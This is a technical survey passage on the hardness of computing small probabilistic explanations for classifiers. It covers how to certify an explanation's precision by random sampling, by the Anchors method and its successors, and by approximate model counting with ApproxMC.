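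Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for monotone networks, in which raising an input never lowers the output. This is true even though, if the decision is 1, a strict check of a candidate set takes only a single run with every free feature set to its lowest value. Suppose a network outputs 1 when each of several committees has at least one member present, and everyone is present in the input. A set of people is then a sufficient reason exactly when it includes a member of every committee. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

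Asking only for very short explanations does not make the problem easy either. Koriche and colleagues report a 2023 proof by Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider that finding smallest explanations is W[2]-hard in *k*, even for monotone networks and τ = 1. Under standard assumptions, the exponent of *d* in the running time must therefore grow with *k*. A 784-pixel image has about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ sets of seven pixels, and checking them all at a million per second would take over a thousand years.

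### Decision trees and data sets

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. For a tree, an explanation's precision is easy to compute exactly by adding up the shares of completions that reach leaves with the answer being explained, so any remaining hardness must come from choosing the features.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest set for a tree at any fixed threshold. The same holds for subset-minimal sets when τ is part of the input, as Izza and colleagues had conjectured. The subset-minimal problem is easy at τ = 1, but below 1 it is NP-hard even to decide whether one can drop some of the fixed features without lowering the precision. Because τ is part of the input, this result does not rule out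 a fast method for finding subset-minimal sets at one particular threshold, such as 0.95.

Approximation also fails for trees, where Kozachinskiy proves the same choice between extremes as for circuits. The proof for circuits embeds a SAT problem, which doesn't work for trees because checking whether a tree is satisfiable only requires looking for a leaf with the right answer. Kozachinskiy instead starts from a problem in which exactly one variable in each clause must be true. The resulting trees are larger than polynomial size, so the theorem relies on a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that SAT has no algorithm with quasi-polynomial running time, such as *n* raised to the power log *n*. Koriche and colleagues list the tree result as NP-hardness, which slightly overstates it.

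Another way to make precision easy to compute is to take the values of the free features from a data set. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there is still no polynomial-time algorithm that finds a subset-minimal set for a neural network or a tree ensemble, even if the data set has only one row.

In the proof, the row is all zeros and the input to explain is all ones. The proof takes a formula that is false when all its variables are 1, and uses a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every input is 1. Any candidate set can be checked with a single run of the network. A set that leaves out some features qualifies exactly when the formula is true with the chosen variables at 1 and the others at 0. A subset-minimal set is therefore smaller than the whole input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

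This result depends on how the definition uses the data set. If precision counts only the rows that match the fixed features, as in the earlier loan table, strict sufficiency on the data is monotone again. Deleting features one at a time therefore finds a subset-minimal set for τ = 1 in about *md*² steps, where *m* is the number of rows.

Bassan and colleagues also state that the smallest set has no bounded approximation, even with one row. This is right for contrastive reasons, since there may be no qualifying set, but it cannot be literally true for sufficient reasons. An algorithm can test the empty set in one run and, if that fails, return the whole input, which is at most *d* times too large. However, the trick of adding extra features still rules out approximation within any factor of *d*¹⁻ᵅ, even with a single row of zeros.

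| Model | Threshold | Task | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | τ = 1 | Check one set | coNP-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| Neural network | τ = 1 | Smallest | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| Monotone network | τ = 1 | Smallest | W[2]-hard in *k* | Ordyniak and colleagues, reported by Koriche and colleagues |
| Neural network | τ < 1 | Check one set | PP-complete | Wäldchen and colleagues |
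| Neural network | τ < 1 | Smallest | NPᴾᴾ-complete | Wäldchen and colleagues |
| Neural network | τ < 1 | Smallest, within a factor of *d*¹⁻ᵅ | Not polynomial unless P = NP | Wäldchen and colleagues |
| Neural network, free values from a data set | τ supplied by the user | Subset-minimal | Not polynomial unless P = NP | Bassan and colleagues |
| Decision tree | Any | Check one set | Polynomial | Barceló and colleagues |
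| Decision tree | Any | Locally minimal | Polynomial | Izza and colleagues |
| Decision tree | τ = 1 | Subset-minimal | Polynomial | Arenas and colleagues |
| Decision tree | τ supplied by the user | Subset-minimal | Not polynomial unless P = NP | Arenas and colleagues |
| Decision tree | Any fixed value | Smallest | Not polynomial unless P = NP | Arenas and colleagues |
| Decision tree | τ < 1 | Smallest, within a factor of *d*¹⁻ᵅ | Not polynomial unless SAT is quasi-polynomial | Kozachinskiy |

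### What the theorems mean for trained networks

These are all worst-case results. They rule out an efficient algorithm that succeeds for every network and every input, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The example with 10,081 features is an artificial function in which most features matter only when 10,001 of them are all 1. Training on photographs or loan records seems unlikely to produce a similar function.

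Turning this intuition into a guarantee is difficult. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that limits on depth or weights do not exclude their hard cases, because networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent them. A useful restriction would have to depend on the structure of the training data, which they considered too poorly understood. They turned to heuristics and tested them numerically. Barceló and colleagues likewise call for an analysis that relies less on the worst case and identifies what makes a model hard to explain in practice.

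Experiments on small models are encouraging. Arenas and colleagues found that SAT solvers can handle practical instances for decision trees, despite the hardness theorems. Izza and colleagues report that locally minimal sets, which are easy to compute for trees, are usually subset-minimal too. Explanations for the binarized networks of Yu and colleagues were also quick to compute. But trees allow exact counting and those networks were small, so these results are weak evidence about image classifiers with millions of weights.

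Other researchers change the problem, for example by explaining the whole classifier instead of one decision, restricting the model to a linear function, or asking for good results only on average inputs.

For an arbitrary network, the theorems limit claims about an explanation's size much more than claims about its precision. If a heuristic returns 40 pixels whose precision is comfortably above 0.95, a few thousand random completions can establish with high confidence that it is at least 0.95. But no known efficient method can show in general that five pixels would not have been enough.

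## Checking an explanation by random sampling

Precision is a share of completions, so one can estimate it the way a pollster estimates a share of voters:

1. Hold the features in the explanation *S* at their original values.
2. Draw values for all the other features from the stated distribution.
3. Run the network on this completion and note whether the decision stays the same.
4. Repeat this *N* times and divide the number of agreements by *N*.

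The procedure uses only the network's outputs, not its weights, so it also works on a model that a company offers only through an online interface. A larger network makes each run slower but does not require more runs.

Drawing the values is easy when the features are independent. When they depend on each other, the free features have to be drawn conditional on the fixed ones, which usually takes a generative model. Drawing whole inputs and discarding those that don't match *S* is rarely practical. With ten fixed yes/no features and uniform inputs, only one draw in 1,024 matches on average.

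### The sample size

Let *p* be the true precision and *p̂* the estimate from *N* independent completions. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr( |*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²*N*).

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva choose *N* so that the right-hand side is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 samples. For ε = 0.01 and the same δ, it is 18,445. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra samples than increasing accuracy. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million only about quadruples the sample, while making ε five times smaller multiplies it by 25.

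Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva used sampling to explain random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They tested the method on 17 tabular datasets with τ = 0.95. On a German credit dataset with 21 features, explanations averaged 3.2 features, compared with 12.3 in the strict version. The average time per explanation ranged from 0.13 to 6.6 seconds across the datasets.

### Testing many sets

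A search for a small explanation tests many sets. Dividing δ equally among *d* tests keeps the total failure probability at or below δ, because the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual chances (the union bound). Each test then needs ln(2*d*/δ)/(2ε²) samples. The bound holds even if earlier results determine which set is tested next, provided every test draws new completions.

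For a 784-pixel image with ε = 0.01 and a total δ of 0.05, each test needs 51,767 samples. One pass over the pixels takes about 41 million network runs, or more than an hour at 10,000 images per second. The correction increases the samples per test by a factor of only 2.8, so most of the computation comes from running 784 tests. With ε = 0.05, the pass takes 1.6 million runs, or less than three minutes at the same speed.

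A user who only needs a guarantee on precision can avoid most of this. They can choose a set of features with any heuristic, then check it with a single test on new completions, which takes 18,445 runs for ε = 0.01. This does not guarantee that every feature in the set is necessary. If the set fails and they try another, δ must cover both tests.

### Samples without a failure

Fewer samples are enough if a user wants to know that failures are rare but not how rare. If a share *q* of completions changes the decision, the chance that *N* random completions all keep it is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. For *q* = 0.01 and *N* = 299, this is just under 5%. So 299 samples without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The table compares this sample size with the one Hoeffding's inequality requires when the tolerance equals the failure rate.

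| Failure rate to rule out | Samples needed, all without a failure | Hoeffding samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | about 1.8 × 10¹² |

However, the test rejects many good sets. A set with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of producing no failures in 299 samples. Allowing one failure means the test rejects fewer good sets, but it raises the sample size to 473.

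Both methods need many samples when failures are very rare. Ruling out a failure rate of *q* takes about 3/*q* samples, even if none of them fails. Measuring the rate takes more, because nearly all the information comes from the failures. Estimating it to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence requires roughly 400 failures, or about 400 million samples if the rate is one in a million. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* objects to sampling methods because they can never establish τ = 1.

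### Stopping early

These sample sizes are valid only if the user fixes *N* in advance. Suppose someone draws 299 completions, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 473 and accept the set if no second failure appears. Each plan is valid on its own, but a user who combines them this way will accept a set with a failure rate of 1% about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this problem for claims about a network's internal parts, such as whether a small circuit accounts for a behaviour. These claims also concern the average of a score between 0 and 1, so the same statistics apply to precision. The paper uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals, one per sample size, that all contain the true value with probability 1−δ. The user can therefore check the results after every run and stop at any time.

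The simplest version gives the *n*th check a failure probability of 6δ/(π²*n*²), and these probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many checks. It needs about 4,170 samples to reach a tolerance of 0.05 with δ = 0.05, compared with 738 when the sample size is fixed in advance.

A second version, which was 10 to 30 times more efficient in Asiaee's experiments, treats the samples as a series of bets. To test whether the precision is above 0.99, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit and bets on agreement at odds that would be fair if the precision were exactly 0.99. If the precision is 0.99 or lower, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So if the gambler does reach 20, we can be 95% confident that the precision is above 0.99.

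A gambler who bets everything each time reaches 20 units after 299 agreements but loses it all at the first failure. This strategy is the same as the zero-failure test. Asiaee limits the size of the bets. At the largest bet allowed, 601 agreements in a row are enough, and a failure adds about 137 samples to the test instead of ending it.

### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the best-known sampling method. An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions all hold for the input. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor predicts a positive label for similar sentences that contain both "not" and "bad". In tables, a condition can be a range, as in "if the credit score is at most 649, predict a bad loan". In images, the features are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

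Anchors draws completions of a text by replacing the free words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. The **coverage** of a rule is the probability that it applies to a random input near the original. Anchors searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the threshold τ with confidence 1−δ.

The search starts with the empty rule and adds one condition per round. To avoid wasting most samples on poor candidates, the method treats the choice of candidate as a multi-armed bandit problem, like finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It repeatedly samples the candidate with the best estimate and whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit, until the second can be better than the first by at most ε. A beam search keeps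 the ten best rules after each round, so that one poor choice does not ruin the result.

The method provides guarantees at two steps. In each round, it selects candidates whose precision is within ε of the best available, with confidence 1−δ. Before accepting a rule, it keeps sampling until the lower limit of the confidence interval for the rule's precision is above τ. But the published algorithm uses δ = 0.05 in every round, so over five rounds the union bound guarantees only that the chance of any error is at most 25%. The selection tolerance was also loose, at ε = 0.1.

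The search does not guarantee the coverage or length of the final rule. As Koriche and colleagues point out, reaching the threshold is trivial because a rule with every feature has a precision of 1, and the beam search has no bound on how much longer its rule can be than the shortest one. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example near a decision boundary, where the anchor for an income prediction needs nine of the twelve features.

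In tests on small neural networks with τ = 0.95, anchors had an average precision of 95.6% on new rows of an income dataset, 96.7% on loans and 93.4% on re-arrests. Coverage was low, and the average rule for re-arrests applied to only 1.1% of the rows. In a study with 26 students, those who had seen anchors predicted the model's decisions with 87% to 100% precision, depending on the task. With LIME, a popular method that assigns a weight to each feature, the range was 57% to 98%. Students could answer "I don't know", and they did so more often with anchors.

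Later work mostly changed parts of the method. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) note in *A Sea of Words* that the default software minimises the length of the rule instead of maximising coverage, which takes a lot of computation. The original method pasted another picture over the free superpixels, so *GANchors* (2019) uses generative models to produce more realistic images.

*MAnchors* stores an unfinished rule for each input it explains. For a similar new input, it swaps in the closest matching features and continues the search from that rule. For the language model Llama 3 8B, the average time per explanation fell from 513 to 59 seconds, with 87% fewer samples, while the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words. However, these experiments used δ = 0.6, which is 40% confidence by the paper's definition. At 95% confidence, the search would need more samples with or without stored rules.

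### Replacing the greedy search

In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) replace the round-by-round search with a solver. They draw one sample of inputs and record the network's decision on each. A rule predicts the original decision for inputs it applies to and the opposite decision for the rest. The solver finds the rule with at most *k* features that makes the fewest errors on the sample. They report higher precision than Anchors across their datasets.

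The guarantee concerns the average over random inputs. Its proof holds the rule fixed while the input varies, although the solver chooses a new rule for each input. A weaker bound holds for every input. All the exceptions to a rule are among its errors, so the rule's failure rate on the inputs it covers is at most its error rate on all inputs divided by its coverage. For example, a rule that covers 10% of inputs and is wrong on 2% of all inputs could fail on up to 20% of the inputs it covers.

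In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for explanations that give weights to *k* yes/no features. The failure rate is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the error of the linear model, where a larger σ keeps random inputs closer to the original. For five features, the factor is 32 under uniform inputs but about 1.3 at σ = 3, where each feature has about a 5% chance of changing. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

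*Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026) adapts the 2024 method to neural networks that solve planning problems step by step, such as choosing which customer a delivery vehicle should visit next. In the delivery problem, each feature is a customer, with its location, demand and time window. The paper's definition of sufficiency differs from precision as used so far. The method adds slight random noise to the whole problem and compares the network's choice on the noisy problem with its choice after masking the data of every customer outside *S*. The set *S* is sufficient if the two choices agree with probability at least 1−ε.

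The algorithm ranks the customers by an importance score, then tests the top one, the top two and so on, up to the top 25. Because it may run 25 tests before it stops, Afifi divides δ by 25, an application of the union bound that statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. With ε = δ = 0.2, this raises the number of samples per test from 29 to 70.

On routing problems with 50 customers, the algorithm found a sufficient set for 40 of 64 decisions. These sets had 4.97 customers on average, with a median of 2. For the other 24 decisions, the choices agreed less than 20% of the time at every size tested. Most of these decisions were near-ties between two options, where noise can easily change the choice. The correction changed none of the outcomes, as the runs with 29 samples gave the same sets.

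The guarantee is weaker than it looks because ε is both the permitted share of disagreements and the sampling tolerance. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm accepts a set when the observed agreement is above 80%, but this estimate may be off by 20 percentage points. We can therefore be 80% confident only that the true agreement is above 60%.

Afifi also states that the result is a sufficient set along one ordering, not necessarily the smallest sufficient set. If the two customers that matter are ranked first and twentieth, the algorithm returns twenty customers. Finding the smallest set is hard mainly because one would have to run the network on each of the 2⁵⁰ subsets of 50 customers. Correcting for that many tests would require only 462 samples, since the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of tests.

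*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives a guarantee relative to the best set, but for the different problem of finding one set of *k* features that explains the whole classifier. The set's precision is averaged over random inputs. The algorithm queries the network to estimate how strongly its output depends on each combination of features, discards features with little influence, and tries every set of up to *k* features among the rest. With confidence 1−δ, the average failure rate of the set it returns is within ε of the lowest possible.

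The new algorithm can find explanations that greedy search misses. If a decision depends on whether an even number of three features are 1, fixing one or two of them leaves the precision at 1/2, so a search that adds one feature at a time has no basis for choosing the first two. On functions of this kind with at least two relevant features, a greedy method found the best set in 7 of 120 runs, while the new algorithm found it every time.

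The new algorithm's advantage over the greedy method was smaller on real data. For small neural networks trained on nine tables with 8 to 20 features, the new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method found it in 211. The greedy method's average failure rate was never more than 0.018 above the optimum. The greedy method took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes at *k* = 5 on the five datasets with published times. Koriche and Bounia used only a hundredth of the samples their theorem requires and set ε to 0.35, which is loose because the average failure rate of any set is at most 0.5. With about 60 features, a run took several hours and no feature passed the influence test, so the guarantee held only trivially.

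## Checking an explanation by approximate model counting

Sampling uses only the network's outputs. Model counting also uses its weights: one program translates the network into a logical formula, and another counts the variable settings that make the formula true, known as its solutions. If all completions are equally likely, precision is a ratio of two counts:

precision(*S*) = #(*N* AND *S* AND *V* AND original decision) / #(*N* AND *S* AND *V*).

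Here # is the number of solutions, *N* is a formula that links the inputs to the decision, *S* fixes the features in the explanation, and *V* describes which inputs are valid. In the three-variable example, fixing *x*₁ at 1 leaves four solutions, three of which have the value 1, so the precision is 3/4.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues introduced this approach in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019) to check the precision that Anchors reports. They applied it to binarized networks, which can be translated exactly into logic.

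### Writing a binarized network as a formula

A neuron in a binarized network receives inputs *x* that are all −1 or +1, and computes its output in three steps:

1. The linear map computes *y* = *a*·*x* + *b*, where every weight in *a* is −1 or +1.
2. Batch normalization rescales the result to *z* = α(*y* − μ)/σ + γ, using constants learned in training.
3. The output is +1 if *z* is at least 0, and −1 otherwise.

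The constants *b*, α, μ, σ and γ are real numbers, which are awkward to express in logic. But the output depends only on the sign of *z*. If α is positive, *z* is at least 0 exactly when

*a*·*x* ≥ μ − *b* − γσ/α.

The left side is a sum of +1s and −1s and therefore an integer, so rounding the right side up to an integer does not change when the inequality holds. The three steps can therefore be written as one integer inequality. If α is negative, the inequality reverses direction.

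For example, take a neuron with weights (1, 1, −1), *b* = 0.3, μ = 0.5, σ = 2, α = 1.5 and γ = 0.6. The right side is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.6. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron outputs +1 when the sum is 1 or 3. This happens when at least two of the conditions *x*₁ = +1, *x*₂ = +1 and *x*₃ = −1 hold.

SAT solvers usually take a formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. A clause joins variables or their negations with OR. Let *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ be true when the corresponding input is +1, and let *v* be true when the output is +1. Six clauses describe the neuron completely:

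- (NOT *v* OR *u*₁ OR *u*₂), (NOT *v* OR *u*₁ OR NOT *u*₃), (NOT *v* OR *u*₂ OR NOT *u*₃)
- (*v* OR NOT *u*₁ OR NOT *u*₂), (*v* OR NOT *u*₁ OR *u*₃), (*v* OR NOT *u*₂ OR *u*₃)

The top row allows *v* to be true only if at least two conditions hold, and the bottom row forces *v* to be true whenever two of them do.

Larger neurons need a more compact encoding. For a neuron that requires at least 13 of 25 conditions, listing every combination in this way takes about 10.4 million clauses. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter, which adds variables for partial results such as "at least 4 of the first 9 conditions hold". The same neuron needs about 325 of these variables, each linked to earlier ones by four clauses, for a total of about 1,300 clauses.

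Another option is to keep the arithmetic. A pseudo-Boolean constraint is an inequality over variables that are 0 or 1, and two of them describe the example neuron:

*u*₁ + *u*₂ + (1 − *u*₃) + 2(1 − *v*) ≥ 2
*u*₁ + *u*₂ + (1 − *u*₃) − 2*v* ≤ 1

If *v* is 1, the top inequality requires at least two conditions to hold and the bottom one is always true. If *v* is 0, the top one is always true and the bottom one allows at most one condition to hold. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva found that a solver for such constraints was slightly faster on binarized networks than ordinary SAT solvers.

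The last layer compares the class scores, which adds one more inequality and a variable for the decision. A single-variable clause is enough to fix a yes/no feature.

### Counting only the inputs

A solution to the complete formula sets all its variables, including many that are not inputs to the network, but precision concerns only the inputs. The extra variables don't affect the count if the inputs determine them, as in the six clauses above, where the eight possible inputs give eight solutions. With only the top row of clauses, however, *v* can be false even when at least two conditions hold, so four of the inputs count twice and the formula has 12 solutions.

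Projected counting avoids this problem by counting the settings of chosen variables that extend to at least one solution of the whole formula. Meelgroup, which maintains the counting program ApproxMC, gives an example with the clauses (1 OR 2 OR 3) and (3 OR 20), where the numbers are variable names. Counting over variables 1 to 9 gives 7 × 2⁶ = 448. Including variable 20 would give 704.

This method doesn't suit ordinary networks well. Their weights and activations are real numbers, so a neuron's inequality does not reduce to counting how many conditions hold. Encoding the floating-point arithmetic bit by bit would make the formula enormous, because it would have to include circuits for multiplying and adding 32-bit numbers. The count would also be hard to interpret, because about half of all floating-point numbers lie between −1 and 1. Volume is the natural measure for real-valued inputs,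 but computing it requires other methods.

### How ApproxMC works

Narodytska and colleagues found exact counting infeasible even for small models, so they used ApproxMC, which estimates the count. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi published the original version in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). More recent versions work as follows:

1. Use a SAT solver to find solutions one at a time, adding a clause after each to exclude it. If the solutions run out before reaching a set limit, return the exact count.
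2. Otherwise, add random XOR constraints. Each one includes every counted variable with probability 1/2 and requires the number of included variables that are true to be odd, or to be even, with equal chance.
3. Find the smallest number *m* of constraints that leaves fewer solutions than the limit, and count those solutions.
4. Multiply the result by 2ᵐ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new constraints and return the median of the estimates.

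Each constraint keeps about half of the remaining solutions, so *m* constraints divide the solutions into 2ᵐ roughly equal cells and select one. If the formula has *M* solutions, a cell contains *M*/2ᵐ on average. Any two solutions fall in the selected cell independently of each other, so the variance of the cell's count is the sum of the variances for each solution, which is at most the average count. If the average is 60, the standard deviation is at most 8, or 13% of the average. According to *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026), the guarantees of current counters still depend on this variance bound.

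With confidence 1−δ, the final estimate is within a factor of 1+ε of *M*. A smaller ε requires larger cells. The standard limit on the number of solutions in a cell is

9.84 × (1 + ε/(1+ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)².

| Tolerance ε | The estimate is within a factor of | Limit on solutions per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 72 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 4,547 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 101,372 |

The number of repetitions depends mainly on δ. The median is too high only if more than half of the runs are too high, and likewise for too low. With ε = 0.8, the older analysis required 21 runs for δ = 0.1 and 117 for δ = 0.001. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) reduced these numbers to 5 and 19. Its version of the algorithm, later named ApproxMC6, rounds small cell counts up, which makes underestimates less likely. At ε = 0.8, it raises any count below about 35 to that number.

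Suppose an explanation leaves 20 yes/no features free, and 996,147 of the 1,048,576 completions (95%) keep the decision. With ε = 0.8, the limit is 72. Thirteen constraints normally leave 128 completions, of which about 122 keep the decision, which is too many. A fourteenth constraint leaves 64, of which about 61 keep it. If five runs count 58, 60, 61, 62 and 63, the median is 61 and the estimate is 61 × 2¹⁴ = 999,424, or a precision of 0.953. This is close to the true 95%, but the method guarantees only that the precision is at least 0.53 (0.953 divided by 1.8), with 90% confidence.

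### Solver calls and speed

Finding each solution in a cell takes a solver call. *Approximate Model Counting* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi) reports that practical counters spend most of their time on these calls, so researchers have tried to reduce the number of calls or make each one faster.

The original version increased *m* one step at a time and drew new constraints at each step. ApproxMC2 keeps the existing constraints when it adds more. The number of remaining solutions can then only fall as *m* grows, so the search can skip values of *m*. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) reports that, on one formula with 15,475 variables, ApproxMC2 reduced the number of calls from 34,815 to 2,308 and the time from 5.7 hours to 30 minutes.

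Projected counting makes each SAT solver call faster, because the XOR constraints need to include only the variables being counted, and solvers slow down as these constraints get longer. If all 50,000 variables in a formula are counted, an average constraint includes 25,000 of them, but if only the network's 60 yes/no inputs are counted, it includes 30. By 2019, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, the best counters could handle formulas with half a million variables in under two hours, with at least 99% confidence that the estimate was within a factor of 1.8.

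Later versions are faster still. ApproxMC6 solved 1,202 of 1,890 test formulas within 5,000 seconds each, while ApproxMC4 solved 998. On formulas that both solved, ApproxMC6 was 4.68 times as fast on average. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (Lei, Takisaka and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard limit on cell size was chosen to simplify a proof, not for speed. Its version, FlexMC, uses optimised settings and runs 1.65 to 2.46 times as fast as ApproxMC6, depending on ε.

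*Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (Pote, Meel and Yang, 2025) presents ApproxMC7, which checks whether a cell has any solutions instead of counting them. It looks for the largest *m* at which a solution remains. In one case with ε = 13, this took 17 solver calls, while ApproxMC needed 336. However, the method works only for ε above 1, so the estimate can be off by a factor of two or more. This is too inaccurate to estimate a precision near 1, but it can be good enough for counting rare exceptions.

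In practice, the estimates are usually much more accurate than the guarantee requires. Yang and Meel compared theirs with exact counts and found an average error of 0.1, although ε was 0.8. Four estimates fell outside the guaranteed range because of a bug in the program that simplifies formulas before counting. The failure probability δ accounts only for unlucky random choices, not for software bugs. Tan and Yang (2024), in *Approximate Model Counting*, address this with a formal proof of the algorithm's guarantee and a verified program that checks the results of an untrusted counter. This approach still requires trustworthy random numbers.

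### The 2019 audit of Anchors

Narodytska and colleagues trained a binarized network with three internal blocks and about 25 neurons per layer on each of three tabular datasets. The networks' accuracy was 82% on income, 83% on lending and 63% on recidivism. For 300 inputs per dataset, they ran Anchors with τ = 0.95 and estimated each anchor's precision with ApproxMC3.

Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three datasets, but the counts gave lower values. The table shows the average discrepancy over all completions and over those that differ from the original input in at most half of the free features.

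| Dataset | Clauses in the formula | Discrepancy, all completions | Discrepancy, near the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 80,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 290,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Income | 202,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

They concluded that Anchors can report unrealistically high precision, but the counter's guarantees do not establish this. They estimated both the numerator and the denominator of the precision with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. Each count may be off by a factor of 1.8, so the ratio may be off by a factor of 1.8² = 3.24, and even this bound may fail for up to 40% of anchors. On the income data, the average estimate was about 0.65. For a single anchor with this estimate, the guaranteed range runs from 0.20 to 1, which includes the 0.99 that Anchors reported. Only an estimate below 0.31 would rule out 0.99.

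When all combinations of feature values are valid, the denominator is the product of the number of values of each free feature, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva compute it this way. Computing it exactly reduces the factor to 1.8, but 0.65 × 1.8 is still more than 1.

The finding therefore depends on the much smaller errors seen in practice. Narodytska and colleagues cite an average observed error of 0.037 for ApproxMC3 and report similar accuracy for the ratio in their preliminary tests. Errors this small cannot explain a discrepancy of 0.34, but they matter more for the 0.08 on the lending data. If the 0.08 is an average of absolute differences, counting errors alone would produce about 0.04 even if every precision Anchors reported were correct.

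Random sampling would have given a stronger guarantee than the approximate counter. Narodytska and colleagues acknowledge that sampling works very efficiently when the inputs are unrestricted, but they chose a counter because it also handles restricted inputs. With 2,099 random completions per anchor, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that all 900 estimates are within 0.05 of the true values. This takes 1.9 million runs of a tiny network, or about three minutes at 10,000 runs per second.

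The discrepancies are thus probably real, but Anchors may still have estimated precision correctly under its own distribution. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation, because if an anchor's precision under that distribution were really 0.65, the chance of the 59 agreements in a row needed to establish 0.95 would be about one in 100 billion.

The more likely explanation is that Anchors and the counter used different distributions. Narodytska and colleagues do not say which distribution Anchors sampled from. For tables, the standard Anchors software fills the free columns with values from the training data, so common combinations come up often. The counter gives every combination equal weight, even an unusual one such as a teenage widow with a doctorate. This explanation fits the results of Ribeiro and colleagues, whose anchors were about 96% precise on new rows of the same income dataset.

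It is also unclear whether the counts include only valid inputs. The networks represent a column such as occupation with one 0/1 input per category, exactly one of which should be 1. Narodytska and colleagues do not say whether their formulas enforce this. If they don't, the counts include invalid inputs, such as a person with three occupations or none.

The test near the original input is not conclusive, because most of the inputs it covers are not very near it. Suppose an anchor leaves ten features free, each with five possible values. About 320,000 completions differ from the original in at most five of the ten features, and 81% of these completions differ in exactly five.

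### Counting compared with sampling

Counting the completions that keep the decision has little advantage over sampling when precision is high. In the worked example, each run selected 64 completions and used about 61 solver calls to find the ones that keep the decision. Running the network on 64 random completions would be much faster. With ε = 0.01, a run of the counter would cover 65,536 completions, whereas sampling needs 18,445 in total to estimate precision with an absolute error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence.

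Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva compared the two methods and found that they gave similar results for thresholds up to 0.97, but sampling was much faster. For τ = 0.99, they used the counter on binarized networks that classify handwritten digits and limited each count to 120 seconds. Guaranteeing a tolerance of ε = 0.01 could take up to 101,372 solver calls for a single cell, which leaves about a millisecond per call. A larger ε makes the count feasible, and the result may still be accurate in practice, but the guarantee is weaker than the one sampling would provide.

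Counting the exceptions instead gives the tighter bound on the failure rate described earlier, and it only requires changing the decision in the formula. In the worked example, 52,429 completions are exceptions because they change the decision. Ten constraints leave about 51 of them in a cell. If the median count is 49, the estimate is 49 × 2¹⁰ = 50,176 exceptions, which gives an estimated failure rate of 4.8%. The table compares the guarantees at δ = 0.1.

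| Method | Completions found or tested per run | Estimated precision | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting completions that keep the decision, ε = 0.8 | 61 | 0.953 | 0.53 to 1 |
| Counting exceptions, ε = 0.8 | 49 | 0.952 | 0.914 to 0.973 |
| Sampling, difference tolerance 0.05 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 to 1 |

For failures this common, sampling is still the better choice, because about 1,700 samples give a range as narrow as the one from counting exceptions. Counting is better when failures are rare. If the earlier fault detector had 60 switches instead of 20, the empty explanation would have 60 exceptions among 2⁶⁰ completions. Since 60 is below the limit of 72, ApproxMC would find them all in its first step and return the exact count, with no chance of error. Random sampling would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ completions on average to find one exception.

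The failure rate below which counting is faster than sampling depends on how long a solver call takes. Estimating a failure rate to within a factor of 1.8 with 90% confidence requires a sample with about ten failures, so a rate of one in a million takes about 10 million network runs. The number of solver calls needed for counting barely depends on the failure rate, and was between about 1,200 and 2,400 in the ApproxMC2 runs listed in *Constrained Counting and Sampling*. In tests by Pote and colleagues, ApproxMC6 averaged roughly one to three seconds per call on three formulas for binarized networks. At 10,000 network runs per second, counting is therefore probably faster only when the failure rate is below about one in a million.

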